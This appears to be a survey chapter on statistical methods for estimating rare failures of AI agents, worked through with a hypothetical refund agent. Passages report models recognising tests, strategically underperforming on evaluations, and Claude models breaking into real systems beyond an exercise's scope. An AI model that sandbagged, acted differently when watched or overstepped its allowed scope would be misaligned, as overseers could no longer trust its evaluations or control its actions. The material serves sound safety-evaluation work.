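Extrapolating from one attempt to many is harder when the bad outcome takes several stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators often divide such a task into milestones and start the agent several times from each one. The paper's example is a published record in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

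The implications of this record depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance of getting them within B attempts is roughly B·p⁴ when p, the success rate at each milestone, is small. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is roughly (B·p)⁴/24. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent could make at least 169 attempts in the first case, but only 10 in the second, before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. Someone who probes the refund agent for weak points and remembers what worked is closer to the second case.

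### How much a clean record should change a belief

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to draw out harmful behavior from a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much finding none should reassure someone who is unsure whether the model is safe. Kaur works at APIsec, a security company, but the argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

It compares two hypotheses. Under one, the harm rate is p. Under the other, it is lower by some factor, and Kaur mostly uses half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For n clean runs and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is

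(0.999 / 0.9995)^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who initially gave the higher rate a 50% probability should lower it to 44%. After 300 clean runs of the refund agent, the same person would go from 50% to 46%.

Halving the odds takes 138 clean trials when the higher rate is 1%, 1,386 when it is 0.1%, and 138,629 when it is 0.001%. Kaur assumes that a benchmark could feasibly include at most 100,000 trials, so a clean result could not halve the odds if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Both the limit and the target of halving the odds are choices, and a team with very cheap runs could go further. But the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so running ten times as many trials only reaches a rate ten times lower.

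Halving the odds is also a low standard. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, someone starting from even odds should want them to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 trials without a failure at a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

A more sensitive scoring rule can help where a bigger benchmark can't, because p is the rate of whatever the grader counts. Suppose both kinds of timeout are equally common and the refund agent retries blindly after 20% of each. Counting every blind retry, instead of only those that pay twice, doubles p to 0.2%. About 1,500 runs would then have a 95% chance of including at least one.

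Kaur's most surprising result is that a clean record can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 trials and a higher rate of 1%, a clean record favors the safer hypothesis by almost 14 to 1. One failure also favors it, by almost 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate should have failed about five times. The clean record is stronger evidence here, but both results favor the same hypothesis. A single failure counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. Between about 0.13% and 0.27%, that failure is weaker evidence than a clean record would be, and below 0.13% it is stronger.

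All this concerns how often a model fails. If the requirement is that something never happens, as with the refund agent's safety property, one confirmed double refund shows that the agent has violated it, however low its failure rate.

Kaur then applied the arithmetic to eight evaluation suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. On seven of them, a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. None is large enough to meet that standard for a model with a 0.1% harm rate, which would have a 12% chance of a clean result on the largest suite and a 59% chance on AdvBench. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between two models, an evaluation would need about 3,700 prompts for each model, more than any of the suites contains.

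The audit uses each suite's size and an assumed harm rate, so it doesn't measure how good the questions are. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, uses harmless requests to check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test. Still, suites of this size are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare ones.

### Statistical model checking

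Statistical model checking uses sampling to check the kind of formal properties described in the previous section. The tester writes the property in a formal language and runs the system many times, and a program checks whether each run satisfies it. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) contrasts this with the numerical calculation used in probabilistic model checking. Sampling is less exact but doesn't need a list of states.

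The requirement can include a probability. Dantas and colleagues describe a temporal logic in which one can write

P≥0.999 [no order is refunded twice]

meaning that the property in brackets holds in at least 99.9% of runs. The refund agent meets this requirement exactly, with nothing to spare.

To estimate such a probability, a tester can use a bound due to Okamoto and, in a more general form, to Hoeffding. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) gives the number of runs needed for the estimate to be within ε of the truth with confidence 1 − δ:

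n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, n is ln 40 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs.

The formula contains no term that describes the system. Each run gives a yes or no, and the share of yeses across independent runs approaches the true probability at a rate that doesn't depend on the system's number of states. An opinion poll likewise needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. The repaired refund agent has six states with one order and about 7 billion with twenty. In both cases 18,445 runs are enough, although each run takes longer with twenty orders.

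The structure of the system matters again if runs have no fixed end. Someone checking whether an order is ever refunded twice has to decide when a run has gone on long enough. The method in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) stops a run once it has very probably entered a group of states that it can never leave. This requires the smallest transition probability in the system, which nobody knows for a language model. A harness that limits the number of tool calls avoids the problem.

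The figure of 18,445 runs is also less useful for rare failures, since it allows an error of 0.01, ten times the refund agent's failure rate. Guaranteeing an error of 0.0005 with the same formula would take 7.4 million runs, because the formula has to hold for every possible rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which includes the zero-failure bound as a special case, is much narrower for rates near zero. In 18,445 runs the refund agent would fail about 18 times, and the interval would then place its rate between about 0.06% and 0.15%.

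Published uses of statistical model checking with language models are small so far. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied it to a simulated population in which a language model controlled one member. Twenty simulations were enough to reach the requested precision, an interval no wider than 0.1, because the results varied little. They took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds for the version without a language model.

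### Stopping early

A tester who only needs to know whether an agent's failure rate is above or below a threshold may not need to fix the number of runs in advance. In sequential testing, the tester examines the evidence after every run and stops once there is enough to decide. The standard method, from the statistician Abraham Wald, requires two hypotheses about the failure rate with a gap between them. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) calls this gap an indifference region, because the tester will accept either verdict if the true rate lies inside it.

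Suppose a sequential test compares the hypothesis that an agent passes at least 90% of runs with the hypothesis that it passes at most 80%. Each pass multiplies the likelihood ratio of the second hypothesis to the first by 0.8/0.9, and each failure doubles it. With a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one, the test accepts the agent when the ratio falls to 0.105 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 18. If the agent never fails, the test accepts it after 20 runs.

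Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses this method to check whether an agent has become worse after a change to its model, instructions or tools. In experiments with four models, the sequential test took 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, a saving of 78%. However, every agent passed every run. An unbroken series of passes is the quickest route to acceptance, and it always has the same length, which explains why the number of runs didn't vary. The experiments did not show how many runs the test needs for an agent that sometimes fails, or how often it catches one that has become worse at its task. (A separate technique compares details of the traces, such as their length and the tools used, and did pick up changes in behavior that left the pass rate at 100%.)

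Sequential testing helps much less with a rare failure. To decide between failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1% with a 5% risk of error each way, Wald's test needs 5,885 clean runs. A tester who only wants an upper bound of 0.1% needs 2,995, and no stopping rule can lower that number. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a minimum for the average number of clean runs that any valid procedure needs, including one that decides when to stop as results come in. For a single-step task, their formula also gives 2,995. Early stopping does save runs on bad agents. An agent that fails in 5% of runs takes about 20 runs on average to show its first failure, and the tester can stop there.

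*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation cheaper, notes that savings depend on how difficult the decision is and that early stopping needs a rule designed for it. Ordinary bounds assume that the tester fixed the number of runs beforehand. A developer might instead respond to every double refund by slightly changing the agent's instructions and restarting the count from zero. If the changes have no effect, each new count still has a 5% chance of reaching 2,995 clean runs, so the faulty agent will eventually pass.

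*Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting an agent's conversations. If 150 in a row contain no new kind of decision, the rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of future conversations will contain one. The paper acknowledges that this confidence is only approximate because the check is repeated after every conversation, and that the count must restart when the mix of tasks changes. Bayesian methods let a tester stop at any time, but according to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), they can also give wrong results if the model changes during testing or if earlier results influence the choice of test items.

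### Runs that are not independent

Every formula so far treats the runs as independent draws from the same source. But as Milletarì and Kundu point out, repeating one task gives no information about the others. If the refund agent retries blindly only when a customer sounds angry, 3,000 runs with a polite customer will show no blind retries.

Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If the runs come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, dividing the number of runs by

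1 + (m − 1)ρ

gives the approximate number of independent runs they are worth. With 12 customer requests, 25 runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, 300 runs are worth about 88. A clean record then limits the failure rate to a little over 3%, not 1%. Kaur calls this a first approximation and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

Published results don't always include the numbers needed for this correction. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of responses judged more harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that led to at least one such response, but not the share of all responses, which is closer to what users would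 experience.

Runs can also share a hidden cause. Bhardwaj points out that some model providers store responses and return the same one to identical requests, so a hundred runs may contain little more information than one. A provider might also update the model halfway through a test. Testers who work in a simulator can prevent some of these problems. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) evaluate controllers trained by trial and error, using a new random starting state and new random disturbances for every run. Someone testing an agent can reset the shop's database in the same way, but can't control the provider's servers.

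How much an agent's outcomes vary on the same task is a separate question. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by running models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)². The score is 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if the split is three to two.

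Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest were not reliably more consistent on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The order matters for the refund agent, because a look-up prevents the double payment only if it comes before the retry.

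These results are a good reason not to trust a single successful run, but a high consistency score doesn't rule out rare failures. The refund agent would get a perfect score on its one task 99.5% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would likewise hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

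### Test conditions and graders

A bound from testing applies only to the conditions of the test. If problems at the payment company raise the share of runs with a timeout after payment from 0.5% to 10%, the refund agent's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Kaur argues more generally that if all the harm comes from a kind of input that is very rare in the test and very common in use, a test with no failures puts no bound on the harm in use. A bound requires some assumption about how the test inputs are related to the inputs in use.

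Kaur also compared the text of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Some difference is expected, because most people who use chatbots are not trying to misuse them. It matters more whether the test prompts resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

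Graders can also miss failures. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) reports that a language model used as a judge approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect answers it was given. Those were answers to single questions, and a judge of agents' actions might do better or worse. If a grader missed double refunds at these rates, a tester would need between about 4,800 and 50,000 clean runs, instead of 2,995, to support the same bound.

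The answer key can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. If a failure is defined precisely enough, a program can do the grading. Elkoussy and Perez check traces against formal rules, without a judge. For the refund agent, a program can count the payments recorded for each order, as long as it reads the payment system's records and not the agent's log.

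### Models that recognize a test

Testing also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. A language model may be able to detect a test, for example because the customer's name is obviously invented or the shop has only three products. Suppose the refund agent's model recognizes 90% of test runs as tests and always checks before retrying in those runs. Its failure rate in testing falls to 0.01%, and 2,995 runs then have a 74% chance of showing no failures, although real customers still face the original rate.

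Kaur treats this as a practical concern, citing a 2025 paper by van der Weij and colleagues which found that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations. That finding shows that models have this ability, but not how often they change their behavior in tests without being told to. If a model adopts a single policy whenever it detects a test, Kaur argues, all the runs reflect that policy. Adding more runs, or combining several tests that the model recognizes, then gives much less information than the number of runs suggests.

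One partial safeguard is a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Testers run the evaluation on it and record how often they catch the fault. For the refund agent, they could use a version built to retry blindly after every timeout. Even that version would get through 300 ordinary runs undetected 22% of the time, because the timeout occurs so rarely. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The model under test may also recognize the evaluation when the reference model did not, which limits what the control can show. An exhaustive check of the harness avoids this problem because it doesn't need to run the language model.

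## How can failures in rare branches be found and their probability estimated?

A failure can be rare for different reasons, and the reason largely determines how a tester should look for it.

Sometimes the model makes an unlikely choice in a common situation. Once in 100,000 ordinary conversations, for instance, the refund agent might pay a customer who only wanted to know a delivery date. The tester has no special situation to set up, because only the model's output is rare.

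The double refund is a likely mistake in a rare situation, a timeout after payment. A tester who simulates that timeout has a 20% chance of seeing a blind retry in each run and an 89% chance of seeing at least one in ten runs.

A failure can also require many ordinary steps to happen in sequence. The double payment through a pending refund takes five: the payment system is slow, the first refund times out, the model checks the record too early, it tries again, and both payments clear. No single step would look alarming in a trace, and if each has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the full sequence occurs once in 100,000 runs. The data-loss bug that Amazon's engineers found was a failure of this kind and took 35 steps.

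### One mistake with several failure rates

In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The incidents comprised seven runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, so the rate was about one run in 69 million.

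That search was deliberately broad and included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It led to three of the incidents, which comprised six runs, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the situations as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

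Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

These rates are compatible because they have different denominators. The model was likely to make the mistake once it was in the situation, but the situation was uncommon. Anthropic says its tests before release had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Running the existing tests more often would not have added that situation.

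### From a rate per run to failures per day

If an agent fails with probability p in each run, n runs contain np failures on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. This model would give one harmful reply a day on average and, if the queries are independent, would have a 63% chance of giving at least one on any given day.

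| Failure rate per run | 10,000 runs a day | 1 million runs a day | 1 billion runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | 1,000 a day | 1 million a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | One every 10 days | 10 a day | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | One every 2.7 years | One every 10 days | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | One every 274 years | One every 2.7 years | 1 a day |

If failures cluster, the averages in the table still hold, but the chance of a day without any failure changes. For example, a breakdown at the payment company could cause a month's worth of double refunds in an hour, followed by weeks with none.

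Measuring such rates directly takes many runs. The standard error of the rate observed over n runs, as a fraction of the true rate p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing this to 10% takes about 100/p runs, which is 100,000 runs for the refund agent and 10 million for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

A red team might try thousands of unusual prompts and find one that causes a failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this doesn't establish how often the failure happens.

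Finding failures and estimating their probability can also need very different numbers of runs. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 safety-test prompts to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so five were enough to measure the overall rate well. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554, so testing with five responses missed about half of the dangerous prompts that 150 responses identified.

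A program trained on the five-response results predicted which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later, so that more of them could be found with less testing. Among the 10% it ranked as riskiest, 40.8% produced an unsafe response in the longer test, compared with 16.0% of all the apparently safe prompts. Choosing the prompts most similar in meaning to known failures worked almost as well. However, the automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 checked responses, so some of the newly found failures are probably grading errors.

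Evaluators can also look for failures by restarting a model from points inside a recorded run. Anthropic did this with its models, using the transcripts of the incidents. One internal model had originally stopped its attack after realizing that the systems were real. In most of the reruns it continued the attack, so from that point a bad ending was more likely than the fairly good one in the original transcript.

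### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A small test can provide information about failures that are too rare to appear in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to forecast what will happen when a model receives far more queries than it did in testing.

The basic quantity is a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to it shows a particular behavior. Two queries may each get a safe response when tested once, even if their elicitation probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a billion. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

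Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) and roughly estimate Q(1,000), but it contains no direct evidence about Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large values, gives conditions under which the top of a distribution has a simple shape known as a Gumbel tail. For scores with such a tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

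ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to a larger n, and converts the result back into a probability. Along this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose the refund agent's tester forces a timeout after payment and measures the chance of a blind retry for each of 1,000 customer requests. One request in 100 has a chance above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a chance above one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the next tenfold increase takes it to −2.67 and the one after that to −1.78. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests is therefore about 1.7%, even though the tester may never have seen a blind retry. (These figures are far lower than the agent's usual 20%, to show how the method works when the mistake is rare.)

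Jones and colleagues also use the forecast to calculate two other measures of risk: the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each of n queries once.

For their misuse tests, another model wrote 100,000 queries requesting dangerous technical information on each of 19 subjects. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training, all of which have since been superseded by newer models. Sampling each query often enough to measure tiny probabilities would have been very slow, so in most experiments they calculated the model's probability of producing one specific harmful text or keyword. This is a proxy, because a model can give the same information in other words.

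Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts of the single riskiest query, across all test and deployment sizes, the share was 72%. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

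Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also warn that a line through only ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. An attacker who learns from each response, or a new kind of customer request, would break that assumption.

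### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. The tester runs an altered system in which failures are frequent, and gives each run x the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the run's probability in the real system and q(x) is its probability in the altered one, which statisticians call the proposal. The estimated failure rate after n runs is

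(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other. If the altered system produces a run ten times too often, that run counts one-tenth as much, so the estimate is correct on average.

For the refund agent, the tester could raise the share of runs with a timeout after payment from 0.5% to 50%. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 would include the timeout, and the agent would pay twice in about 100 of them. Each double payment has a weight of 0.005/0.5, or 0.01, so the estimate is 100 × 0.01 / 1,000, which is the correct rate of one in a thousand. Its standard error is about 9.5% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 111,000 runs to be as precise.

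This works because the tester can get the real rate of timeouts from the payment company's logs and has changed only one probability. If the rare event is the model's own choice, the tester has to alter the language model instead. The weight is then a product with one factor for each token the model writes. A 1% difference at each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, multiplies to a factor of about 21,000. Long agent runs can therefore have very different weights, and an estimate may depend almost entirely on one or two runs.

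### When the altered model misses a form of failure

The altered model must be able to produce every failing run the real model can. If it can't produce some of them, the estimate leaves those runs out and is too low no matter how many samples the tester takes. Giving those runs a tiny probability in the altered model satisfies the mathematical condition but hardly helps in practice.

Suppose the refund agent pays twice in one run in a thousand. In nine out of ten of these runs, the model writes that the first refund failed. In the rest, it writes that the customer insists on another attempt. The tester alters the model so that it gives in to insistent customers. Double payments attributed to the customer's insistence now occur in 10% of runs, but those attributed to a failed refund occur in only one run in a million.

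A batch of 1,000 altered runs will then usually contain about 100 double payments, all of the second form with a weight of 0.001. The resulting estimate is one in 10,000, which is ten times too low. The tester sees no sign of the error, because the batch contains many failures and their weights are equal. About one batch in a thousand will include the first form, whose weight of 900 raises the estimate to 90%. The average estimate over all possible batches is exactly right, but a tester with only one batch will usually get the low estimate.

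Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They monitor the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the samples. This detects unstable weights, but not a form of failure that never appeared in the samples. A tester can partly guard against such gaps by altering the model in several ways and comparing the estimates. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the lower ones may be missing a form of failure.

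### Altering language models to estimate rare outputs

Angell and colleagues alter a model by steering its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They calculate the average difference between its activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model writes. They can also mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, which ensures that any output of the original model remains possible. Or they can switch back to the original after the first few tokens, which limits the number of tokens that contribute to the weight. They use a small pilot run to choose the combination likely to give the most stable estimates.

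One study tested five models with at most 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful queries, without using tricks to get around the models' training. When the models always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. When it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per query, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. The corresponding figures for Olmo-3-7B, the best performer, were 0.3% and 17.9%.

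An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, and its mistakes add up in such large samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a query with no harmful responses would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The share of queries with at least one harmful response is therefore less reliable than the estimated rate of harmful responses for a query that produced many of them.

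Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also change a query's estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one customer's request may therefore be far off for another customer who words the same request differently.

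Steering needs examples of the failure, which may be hard to get if the failure is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues developed Iterative Unalignment, which changes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) without such examples. The tester supplies a smooth score that rises as an output gets closer to the failure, and training adjusts the model to increase that score. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model at each token. The penalty increases if the effective sample size gets too low.

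The ideal score would be the probability that the run eventually fails, given what the model has written so far. Calculating it would mean solving a probabilistic model checker's equations over every possible continuation. The small language model GPT-2 can produce about 10^47 different ten-token outputs, so Yang and colleagues use a score that takes less computation.

The evaluation covered more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The true probabilities of these events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, could be established independently. For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with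 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

### Measuring a common failure and extrapolating to a rare one

Another way to make a failure more common is to reverse the training that suppressed it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training. For each possible next token u, they calculate

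log p_α(u) = log p_before(u) + α·[log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the model after training, and 0 gives the model before it. Higher values go further in the unsafe direction.

Their main example is a model that has to write code that compares two secret values. The code is faulty if its running time could reveal something about the secret. Two thousand attempts usually produced no faulty code, either before or after the extra training, so an ordinary test could not show whether the training had helped.

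ALE first takes 128 samples at each of several values of α and measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, which doesn't require grading the samples. It uses these measurements to identify a value of α at which failures should be common but their rate has not yet leveled off. In the example, that value was 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 graded attempts failed at it.

The method then estimates how quickly the failure rate changes with α. For each failing output, the token probabilities show how much more or less likely that output would become if α changed slightly. The average over the failing outputs, s, is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. If P* is the rate measured at α*, the forecast for another value β is

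P(β) = P* · exp(s·(β − α*))

The line is extended 5.5 units, from 4.5 to −1, so an error of 0.2 in its slope changes the estimate threefold. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of rates measured directly and independently. With up to about 1,000 graded attempts, the method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same attempts, which gives a practical test of under-coverage. On short pieces of code, where failures took only one form, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. On longer functions, failures took several forms, and the amplified model didn't always reproduce them all. Importance sampling then gave estimates that were far off in some cases, while extrapolation from a moderate α avoided the large errors.

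These methods need access to the model's token probabilities or internals, which the model's developers and users of open-weight models have but most outside testers don't. The experiments also concern single responses, short texts and pieces of code, whereas an agent's run can include dozens of model responses with tool replies in between. The sampling weights would have to remain stable over all of them.

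### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting is useful for failures that develop in stages. The tester defines a series of intermediate events L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, each of which must occur before the next, with the failure F at the end. The probability of failure is then

P(F) = P(L₁) · P(L₂ | L₁) · … · P(F | Lₖ)

where P(L₂ | L₁) is the probability of reaching L₂ from a run that has already reached L₁. The tester starts N runs, keeps those that reach the first event, and makes copies of them to bring the number back to N. Each copy continues with fresh random choices, and the process repeats at the next event.

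In the five-step double payment, about one-tenth of the runs that start each stage reach its end. If the tester starts 1,000 runs at each stage, about 100 will reach the end, and multiplying the five estimates of about 0.1 gives a failure rate of about one in 100,000. This takes 5,000 partial runs. In the ideal case, where the copies at each stage are independent draws from all the runs that reach it, the standard error is about 21% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million complete runs for the same precision.

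This method suits agents fairly well because a tester can save an agent's message log and the shop's database, then restart several copies from the same point. The tester doesn't need the model's token probabilities. But copies made from a few survivors share the same past, so they contain less information than independent runs. If three runs reach the second stage, a thousand copies of them have only three histories up to that point. The stages must also cover every route to the failure. If one stage requires a failed look-up, the tester will discard any run that reaches a double payment without one.

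*Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that explore many variations of a sample, can make the copies more varied. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a text at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors the rare property. They used a small model that writes children's stories and looked for ones that were unusually hard to read. The procedure would carry over easily to agents, by cutting a run at a random tool call. However, when Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000, it never found one.

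Most failures have no obvious intermediate stages, and much of the recent work is about constructing them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's activations. Its method, GA-AMLS, scores each set of activations by how close the model is to producing a particular token, discards the low-scoring sets, and makes varied copies of the rest. The inputs are random and the model always chooses the most likely token, so the method estimates how often an input will trigger a particular output.

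The tests of GA-AMLS used models with one, two and four layers and covered probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over the inputs often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did better than the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two performed almost equally on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. GA-AMLS relies on an approximate description of which activations are typical, and errors in that description carry over into its estimates.

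In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead learn the stages from examples of failures and normal behavior. They calculate that splitting needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of one in 100,000, while direct sampling needs 10 million for a 10% error. On attempts to get around a model's safety training, their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values had a margin of error of about 28%, so the comparison can't show that the method is accurate to within a few percent.

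### Milestone tests and what a failed attempt erases

If an agent never gets past any of the stages, splitting gives an estimate of zero. A tester can still calculate an upper limit by starting the agent from a prepared state at each stage, as in the milestone tests that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyze. They used ten clean tests at each of four milestones to calculate limits of 169 attempts when a failure erases all progress and 10 when the agent keeps its progress.

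The calculation pools all 40 tests. If the agent had the same success probability p at each milestone, it would fail all 40 with probability (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 0.025, for 97.5% confidence, gives p = 8.8%. The product of the four success rates is then at most 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. Ten failures at one milestone would only limit that milestone's success rate to 31%, but if all four rates were that high, the agent would be very unlikely to fail all 40 tests.

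When a failure erases all progress, the necessary streak of four successes can end at any of B − 3 points within B attempts, so the chance of completion is at most

(B − 3) · p⁴

This reaches the permitted 1% at about 169 attempts. When the agent keeps its progress, the limit is ten attempts, because the chance of at least four successes at a success rate of 8.8% per attempt is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

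Tasks with some saved progress fall between these two cases. Suppose a failure sends the agent back to the last checkpoint, and the only checkpoint is halfway through. Under the paper's general formula, which counts the possible positions of two streaks of two, the same 40 clean tests support 20 attempts.

The difference grows much larger with more attempts. To support 1,000 attempts at the same risk and confidence, the formula requires 64 clean tests if each failure erases all progress, but 5,264 if the agent keeps all of it. An evaluator therefore has to know what a failed attempt leaves behind before deciding how many tests to run. Files, login details and notes can preserve progress even when the conversation starts afresh.

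The limits rest on the assumption that, whatever happened earlier, the agent is at least as likely to succeed in a prepared state as in the corresponding state in real use. The tests do not check this assumption. It could fail if a prepared state lacks a password that the agent would have found on the way, or a note about which approach had already failed. Splitting avoids this problem within its test environment because its copies continue from states that the agent has reached.

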